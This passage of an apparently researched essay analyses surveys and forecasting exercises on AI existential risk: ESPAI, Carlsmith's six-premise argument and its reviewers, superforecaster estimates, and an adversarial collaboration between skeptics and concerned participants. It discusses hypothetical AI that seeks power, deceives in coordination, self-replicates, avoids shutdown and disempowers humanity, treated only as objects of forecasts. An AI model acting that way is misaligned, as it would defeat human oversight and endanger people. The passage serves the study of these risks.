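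ESPAI's results by experience slightly support the skeptics' version. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their current field. But the gap may reflect more than knowledge, since veterans have also seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing and may have specialized in methods that have little to do with today's most capable systems.

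### The reading experiment

A randomized experiment can separate these explanations, because chance decides who learns about the arguments. Field included one in his survey. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts:

- *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell summarizes the alignment problem.
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, which is mainly about technologies other than AI.
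- *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of how AI might develop in the near future.
- A WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the baseline.

After the reading, respondents were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated and slightly more likely to say that researchers should be concerned, but neither these changes nor the differences between the texts were statistically significant. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing.

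The experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. For the statement that the risks are overstated, the standard deviation of the ratings was 1.19. If people's ratings before and after the reading had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the change would be about 0.75. Comparing the 65 or so people who read one of the three warnings with the 22 who read the WIRED article would give a standard error of:

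0.75 × √(1/65 + 1/22) ≈ 0.19

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a point on the five-point scale (2.8 times the standard error). If the warnings had persuaded a third of their readers to move down by one point, the experiment would more likely than not have missed it. A comparison between a single text and the WIRED article had the same 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 points.

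The correlation between familiarity and concern suggests that any effect would be smaller than this. Even if knowledge fully explained the correlation of −0.23, each step up the familiarity scale would lower agreement that the risks are overstated by only about 0.2 points. Moving from "never heard of it" to "know a little" would lower it by about 0.4 points, and reading an excerpt for less than five minutes would probably have a smaller effect. The experiment was therefore too small to test whether the correlation is causal.

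Field takes the small changes as evidence that experts have robust worldviews that resist new arguments. But an experiment this small would often find no clear effect even if people were quite open to persuasion. Two respondents rejected what they read because it predicted the future of AI by extending a trend line, and one complained of dramatic storytelling without evidence. They had understood the argument and disagreed with it, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain skepticism.

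Detecting an effect of a quarter of a point would take about 140 people in each of two groups, under the same assumptions. Giving participants more than a few minutes of reading would also help. So would asking them again months later, because an immediate change could fade and a skeptical researcher might need time to think before changing their mind. The study should also ask for participants' p(doom), since they could become more concerned without changing their estimate.

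### Prior thought in ESPAI

ESPAI provides a much larger sample and actual probabilities, but it measures how much respondents have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines rather than their knowledge. According to AI Impacts, the answer options range from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in the subject.

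On the 2023 extinction questions, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought "a little" or "very little". On the question about HLMI's long-run impact, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups. Those who had thought more also gave a higher median probability of an extremely good outcome, 15% compared with 10%.

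The difference between 5% and 9% may exaggerate the gap, because so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%. The means would show the size of the gap better, but Grace and colleagues don't report them for these groups.

The paper reports one much larger difference in a table about the long-run question, where 71% of respondents who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These figures can't be right, because if 71% of a group gave more than 10%, its median would be above 10%, and the paper gives the median as 5%.

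The percentages also conflict with the result for the whole sample. They imply that about 1,000 people in the two groups gave more than 10%, but only about 1,030 of all 2,704 people who answered gave 10% or more. That would leave about 30 such answers among the other 970 respondents, or 3%, most of whom had presumably given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought. Such a low share is hard to believe, because people who had thought less and people who had thought more both gave these answers far more often. The medians are consistent with the paper's other results, so they are the better guide until someone recalculates the table from the data.

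The medians are some evidence against the idea that researchers are skeptical because they haven't encountered the arguments. If that were the main reason, most people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines should have given estimates near zero, yet half of them gave at least 5%. They may have picked a modest number because the question made the risk seem worth considering, as Dietterich suspected. If researchers unfamiliar with the arguments tend to give 5% by default, unfamiliarity would raise some people's estimates and lower others'.

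Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about AI risk because it already worries them, so ESPAI can't show whether thinking about it raises p(doom). Someone can also spend years thinking about smarter-than-human machines without reading any safety research, or read an argument once and be convinced. The results of ESPAI and Field's survey are consistent, but the two surveys measure different things.

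### Ratings of alignment and power-seeking

ESPAI also asked about the alignment problem, as formulated by Russell. In 2023, 54% of respondents called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% said it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. However, respondents didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated the alignment problem as more important and more difficult than respondents in 2016 did, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. As with timelines, a group trend can't show how the two beliefs are related among individuals, so the stable median is not enough to conclude that beliefs about alignment have little effect on p(doom).

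The difficulty question is also a poor measure of how likely alignment is to fail, because respondents only rate how hard the problem is compared with other problems in AI. One researcher might think alignment is harder than most but expect a solution decades before anyone builds HLMI. Another might think it is fairly easy but expect companies to skip the work to beat their competitors. The second researcher could have the higher p(doom) despite giving the lower difficulty rating. It would be more useful to ask for the probability that developers will have solved alignment, and will use the solution, by the time HLMI arrives.

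ESPAI's closest counterpart to Field's tool and agent statements is a set of questions from 2023 about AI systems in 2043. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent considered less likely than not. By contrast, 51% of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge. These results may be compatible, because Field set no deadline and asked only about "sufficiently advanced" AIs, which might not exist by 2043.

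ESPAI's public data could be used to test whether people who gave high ratings on these questions also gave a high probability of an extremely bad outcome, but no one seems to have published that analysis. About 650 people rated each trait. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.3 between expecting AI to seek power and that probability would have a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.37, narrow enough to distinguish a moderate relationship from a weak one. Calculating the correlation separately for people who had thought a lot and those who had thought little would show whether the relationship also holds among researchers who know little about the debate.

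## Which steps of the argument carry the disagreement

Correlations across a group only roughly explain why any two people disagree about p(doom). A more direct method is to split the argument into steps and ask each person how likely each step is. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this for his own estimate in 2021, and reviewers and superforecasters later estimated the same steps. The superforecasters thought AI was more likely to become powerful and hard to align than Carlsmith did. They disagreed with him mainly about whether its failures would grow into a permanent loss of human control.

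### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that misaligned AI would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It focuses on what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, make plans to reach objectives, and understand what power over people would let them do.

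| Premise | Claim | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
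| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true. The probability of the timelines premise corresponds to the chance of AGI in the formula for p(doom) with a deadline.

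Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40% because he thought that developers might remove much of the danger by training systems not to seek power, and that tests would expose many problems before deployment. He expected early accidents to serve as warnings, but he also expected the least careful developers to deploy risky systems anyway and put pressure on the rest. He gave disempowerment only 40% because even a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of humanity losing control of the world.

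He called the result unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10%. He didn't say which premises had changed, but raising the probability of disempowerment from 40% to 80% would alone double the original figure. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a double-digit probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline, so it doesn't show whether he had become more worried since 2022.

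### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft of the report and give their own probability for each premise. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy explained that it wanted only a loose sense of their views because the claims were imprecise. Carlsmith published the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and added two reviews in 2022 and 2023.

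The table orders the 12 public reviewers by their total. Nate Soares originally gave three steps instead of six, so his row uses the six rough numbers he added in his comments on the report.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
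| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | None given | >80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
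| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |

Estimates differ most on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, because Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist gave one or both of them tiny probabilities. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek power, and doubted that people would lose power permanently. The computer scientist may have misread the catastrophe premise, so that row is hard to interpret.

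Among the other ten reviewers, the highest estimate for timelines was nine times the lowest, and for high-impact failures it was nearly ten times the lowest. Leaving out Wallace brings the ratio for timelines below four, and leaving out the software engineer brings the ratio for failures below three. For incentives and the final catastrophe, the highest estimate among all ten was only twice the lowest.

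People can reach similar totals from opposite beliefs. Wallace and the software engineer both estimated 2%, but Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 and would probably do enormous damage if they were misaligned. The engineer was confident that they would arrive and that alignment would be hard, but expected early warnings to prevent the worst failures. New evidence that APS systems were close would greatly raise Wallace's total but barely change the engineer's.

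Some reviewers may have anchored on Carlsmith's numbers. Four of them gave the incentives premise 80%, as he had, and Aschenbrenner matched him on three premises in a row. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, avoided this problem by choosing his numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% and then decided that 4% was closer to his view. His result is some evidence that a person can reach a similar total without anchoring.

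The reviews show how estimates can differ, but not how common each view is. Open Philanthropy hand-picked the reviewers, and a thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist, declined to make their review public. The median total is just under 3%, but replacing two or three reviewers could easily have doubled or halved it.

### Splitting the gap between two reviewers

Lifland, a forecaster, gave a total of 30%, about 58 times Aschenbrenner's 0.52%. Each total is the product of the probabilities given to six premises, so taking logarithms turns the gap between the totals into a sum of six differences, one for each premise. Base-2 logarithms measure these differences in doublings. For timelines, the logarithm of Lifland's 65% is −0.62 and that of Aschenbrenner's 25% is −2, so Lifland is 1.38 doublings higher.

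| Premise | Lifland | Aschenbrenner | Ratio | Difference in doublings | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 1.38 | 23.6% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.17 | 2.9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.9 | 0.91 | 15.5% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 65% | 1.4 | 0.47 | 8.0% |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 2.00 | 34.2% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.93 | 15.8% |
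| **Total** | **30%** | **0.52%** | **58** | **5.85** | **100%** |

The two premises about the scale of failure account for 42% of the gap. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He expected other AI systems, better cybersecurity and control over computing power to help. He also gave the final premise only 50%, because he thought AI that escaped correction would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and possibly better ones.

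Garfinkel's total of 0.4% is close to Aschenbrenner's, but the steps contribute differently to Garfinkel's gap with Lifland. Alignment difficulty accounts for 37% of that gap, timelines for 18% and the final catastrophe for only 5%. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. No single step therefore explains why some people have a low p(doom).

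The shares also depend on how Carlsmith divided the argument into premises. Aschenbrenner gave high-impact failures 65% and disempowerment 20%, while the software engineer gave them 10% and 90%. Multiplying each pair gives similar results, 13% and 9%, so the two mostly disagree about whether AI could do a trillion dollars of damage without going on to take over.

A logarithm measures ratios, so a premise's share doesn't show how many percentage points the premise changes the total by. If Aschenbrenner adopted Lifland's number for disempowerment, his total would rise from 0.5% to 2%, and if Lifland adopted Aschenbrenner's, his would fall from 30% to 7.5%. Both totals would change by a factor of four, but Aschenbrenner's would change by 1.5 percentage points and Lifland's by 22.5.

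### The superforecasters' estimates

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have 21 superforecasters review the report. They first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform that other superforecasters also joined. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) gives the medians of everyone's final forecasts from May 2023.

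| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| **First three together** | **21%** | **42%** |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Last three, if the first three are true** | **25%** | **0.5%** |

Going by these medians, the superforecasters thought the first three premises twice as likely as Carlsmith did, but the last three only about a fiftieth as likely. To close the gap, they would need to change their minds about what happens after AI systems start seeking power. Persuading them that powerful AI is coming soon or that alignment is hard would do little.

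Part of the gap comes from different values. Carlsmith considers the final premise largely a question of ethics, since someone who thinks AI might create a good future could accept that people will lose power and still deny that this is a catastrophe. He saw less reason to defer to forecasters on that question. Without the final premise, the superforecasters' estimates for failures and disempowerment still imply a probability about one-twentieth of his.

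Estimates for the timelines premise also depend on how advanced AI is defined. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI. The two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, though Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

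The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%, but multiplying their median estimates for each premise gives only 0.2%. As with the scenarios in Clarke's survey, the two figures can differ without anyone making a mistake, because different people can assign high probabilities to different premises.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat in response, but the written arguments hadn't changed his views much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future.

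### Whether long chains push estimates down

Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that splitting an event into many steps tends to make it look too unlikely. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain may give each step about 50%, which makes the event's probability 12.5% with three steps and 1.6% with six. Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between those figures, and Soares worries that it came mostly from the method.

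Critics call this the multi-stage fallacy. It can come from reluctance to give any premise a probability close to 100%, or from failing to take the earlier premises into account. For example, a forecaster might think society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling dangerous AI. Three successive safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing if society is competent and a 90% chance if it isn't. Each safeguard taken alone has a 50% chance of failing, so a careless forecaster would multiply the three 50% chances together and get 12.5%.

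But if the first safeguard fails, society is probably incompetent, so the chance that the second will fail rises to 82%. If both fail, the chance for the third is 89%. The correct total is:

0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.365

Multiplying conditional probabilities is sound if people assume at each step that the earlier premises are true and update accordingly, though that is hard to do. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking of revising the disempowerment premise, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may also be likely to take over.

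A chain can also leave out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith agreed that his total was a lower bound, since a developer might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity. He thought such cases would add only a percentage point or two. Lifland's estimate rose from 30% to 35–40% when he included every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI.

Carlsmith replied that some events require several things to go wrong, and that a short argument can hide this. For example, someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them should get a very low probability. Disaster from misaligned AI requires at least that people build powerful AI, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it.

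Carlsmith also checked his answer by reducing the argument to three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The total was again about 5%, but the check was weak because he already knew the answer from the longer version and had tried to make the two consistent. Soares got 77% with three steps and about 69% with six. Kokotajlo, who shared his worry about long chains, gave a total of 65% even though his six numbers multiply to 44%. These differences suggest that the format matters, but they are small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%.

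Carlsmith's other check was to restate each premise as a reason for optimism, such as "there won't be strong incentives". Soares pointed out that this doesn't remove the bias, because humanity avoids this catastrophe if even one of the six optimistic statements is true. He suggested a chain that leads to survival instead, using numbers that weren't his own. If survival required at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its probability would be only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might not need all three to survive, so this chain could make survival look too unlikely in the same way.

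The multi-stage fallacy could have lowered most of the reviewers' totals, but it can't explain why those totals differ so much, since nearly all the reviewers used the same six premises. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign some people to estimate the risk directly and others to estimate it in three or six steps. Good Judgment instead asked each superforecaster whether their direct estimate would differ from the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. That is less reliable, because someone who has just calculated a total may adjust their direct estimate to match.

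### A four-step version with two routes to doom

Adding steps to the argument doesn't always lower p(doom). *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which every condition must hold, with one by Soares in which any of several conditions is enough. If there were five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 20% chance, the overall chance would be 67%, and every further route would raise it.

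Growiec and Prettner combine both kinds of model in four steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over key decisions with probability p₂. It is misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If it is aligned at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it can't correct its goals when circumstances change or its original goals turn out to be flawed. This gives two routes to doom:

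p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, misalignment from the start contributes 12.5% and later failure adds about 6%, for a total of 19%. The fourth step raises the estimate because it describes another way for things to go wrong.

Under the formula, people with similar p(doom) estimates can also expect very different futures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over, and p(doom) is about 20%. In another, a takeover is 80% likely but the AI will probably be well aligned, and p(doom) is about 15%. Growiec and Prettner think people will benefit from explosive growth only if AI takes over and stays aligned. The chance of that is about 11% in the first scenario and 65% in the second, so two people with those beliefs could want very different policies.

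In the April 2026 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet collected expert estimates of the four probabilities. The reviews of Carlsmith's report can't supply them, because its argument has different steps. In Growiec and Prettner's model, AI can take over because firms willingly hand it decisions, whether or not it is aligned. Carlsmith's premises cover only AI that seeks power against people's wishes, and Levinstein criticized the report for paying too little attention to people giving AI power voluntarily.

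## Why forecasters and AI risk specialists disagree

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of argument barely brought the two groups closer. A follow-up project in 2023 found that people on the two sides disagreed less about the next few years than about the longer term and about how the world usually changes.

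### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to Hadshar, participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate short-term forecasts.

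The table gives median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The figures for all causes come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The expert column gives the forecasts of AI experts in the first two rows and of experts from every field in the last two.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
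| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Forecasters and AI risk specialists disagreed about AI more than about any other danger. Karger and colleagues, in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), call it puzzling that the participants hardly converged, even though they had an incentive to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words.

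Forecasters and AI risk specialists may disagree because they never had a proper debate about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and were too busy with other questions to absorb them. Another critic, who had taken part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next project partly to test these objections.

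### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports an eight-week adversarial collaboration from April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts whose XPT forecasts for AI extinction had been below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

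Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than in most p(doom) surveys, covering only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the permanent control of AI.

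| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a kind of AI takeover that didn't meet the definition of one. The small convergence is therefore weak evidence that the discussions changed anyone's mind.

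The definition can't explain the gap either. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%. Skeptics thought killing everyone would be harder than killing most people, but they also thought AI was unlikely to kill most people.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations:

- The groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments.
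- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They had different beliefs about how the world works, which went beyond AI.

### Whether they understood each other

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Skeptics read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarized each other's views.

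At the end, everyone wrote down the three best arguments for each side. The concerned participants summarized the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did: extinction requires many things to go wrong, killing everybody is hard, and the arguments for concern are mostly theoretical. The skeptics described the concerned side's case equally well, including the difficulty of alignment, faster progress than forecasters had expected, and commercial pressure to take risks.

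This is good evidence that these 22 people weren't simply misunderstanding each other. It is weaker evidence of how a typical newcomer would react, because the institute had chosen skeptics who gave AI extinction less than 1% in the tournament. Anyone the tournament's arguments had persuaded to give a higher estimate would probably not have qualified.

Opponents in adversarial collaborations also often finish without agreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new experimental results to discuss, whereas participants in the AI project had mainly each other's arguments, many of which they already knew.

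### How to score a crux

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, their estimates should converge once they find out what happened. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and what their p(doom) would be in that case. The institute then calculated what their p(doom) would have to be after a "no".

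Suppose Alice has a p(doom) of 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that her p(doom) would then rise to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if this doesn't happen, because her two possible future estimates have to average out to her present one:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

Alice's estimate would rise by 8 points or fall by 4.3, so the expected size of the change is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 points. A question scores highly only if it has a reasonable chance of changing her estimate by a lot, so a question about an event that would terrify her but that she considers almost impossible gets a low score.

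Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version of this score, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% could be more important than one from 15% to 18%. Their figure for Alice matches the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability p, entropy is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Alice can expect the answer to lower her entropy from 0.500 to 0.490, removing about 2% of her uncertainty. An infallible prediction of whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all of it.

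By the project's standards, a question was good if it would remove 2% of a participant's uncertainty. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the best one for the concerned group would remove 2.4% of the median participant's uncertainty, and the best one for the skeptics would remove 1.2%. When the institute instead picked the best question for each individual, the medians were 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics.

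### One crux for two people

A separate score measures whether the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The institute paired every skeptic with every concerned participant. For 49 of the 121 pairs, one of two versions of this question would reduce disagreement more than any other question with a 2030 deadline.

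The report shows the calculation for Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases). Their pair had the median score of the 121.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| P(doom) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| P(doom) after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| P(doom) after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To calculate the expected gap, the institute needed a single probability of "yes". It converted both forecasts to odds, took their geometric mean and converted the result back, which gave 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

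0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

Learning the answer would therefore bring them about one point closer on average. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the disagreement would shrink by 5.35%, which the institute converts to a remaining gap of 21.48 points.

Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast for the crux is right. If Yael's 31.5% replaces the combined probability, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't consistently expect her own p(doom) to fall. With Blake's 15%, the gap shrinks to 20.9 points, because Blake expects Yael to become less worried as the years pass without self-replicating AI.

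The convergence comes entirely from the more likely "no", which would lower Yael's estimate towards Blake's and hardly change Blake's. A "yes" would raise both estimates and widen the gap between them in percentage points.

### Why short-term questions explained so little

No single question with a 2030 deadline could account for more than about 5–10% of the disagreement. Two popular topics, whether the US would require testing of AI systems before deployment and whether its economy would grow by at least 4% a year, made no difference to the median participant in either group.

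The most informative questions also differed between the groups. Skeptics would learn most from superforecasters raising their estimates, and concerned participants from well-known alignment researchers halving theirs. The median skeptic's estimate would not change if the alignment researchers did this. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw these changes of mind as signs of new evidence, and each group trusted its own kind of expert to recognize it.

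People could also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Ten participants said a year of more than 15% global economic growth by 2070 would raise their p(doom), eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

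These results count against the short-term explanation, but less strongly than they appear to from the percentages. The institute asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together could have a much larger effect. A low p(doom) also limits how much a skeptic can expect to change their mind. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because those cases alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%.

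Participants may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. The institute asked twice what participants' p(doom) would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median answer among concerned participants was 37%. In a later version that allowed about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without the killings. Concerned participants often expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet policy attention was the main reason they gave for lowering their estimates during the project.

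### The next thousand years

Differences about the longer run explained more of the disagreement. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics said it would never happen.

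Skeptics gave several reasons for this 405-year difference. Some important tasks might still need humans after AI had mastered most of the others, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might take much longer to develop than software. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic put the probability of this by 2100 at about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

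The groups' estimates were closer when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
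| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that both groups see a substantial risk but expect it at different times. That is partly right, but the comparison also depends on which outcomes are counted. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the groups' final medians were about 20 percentage points apart. Including milder outcomes widens the gap to 27 points, but it also raises the skeptics' estimate from less than a hundredth of the concerned group's to a fifth. The gap narrows, to 10 points, only when the deadline is extended to a thousand years.

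The groups were probably also imagining different disasters. The median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics. The skeptics had the higher median, 4% compared with 2%, for people misusing AI in a way that greatly reduced human well-being. Two people can therefore agree that AI has a one-in-three chance of going badly but disagree about whether the likely harm is extinction or greatly reduced well-being.

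Participants also disagreed about whether advanced AI would have a reason to remove humans. Concerned participants expected that many different goals would give it one, either because people might interfere or because they used resources that AI needed. Skeptics accepted that this was possible but saw no good reason to think it likely. Some skeptics argued that AI might be indifferent to people, or that violence and deception would do it more harm than good.

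### Views of how the world changes

Skeptics and concerned participants agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and asked why people should do better alongside a more intelligent species.

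The skeptics thought extinction was improbable because it required several unlikely steps, an approach one participant described as "default-success". The concerned group's approach was "default-failure", because they thought survival required several things to go right. Carlsmith and Soares had the same disagreement about long chains of premises, and participants who knew both arguments still couldn't settle which chain to use.

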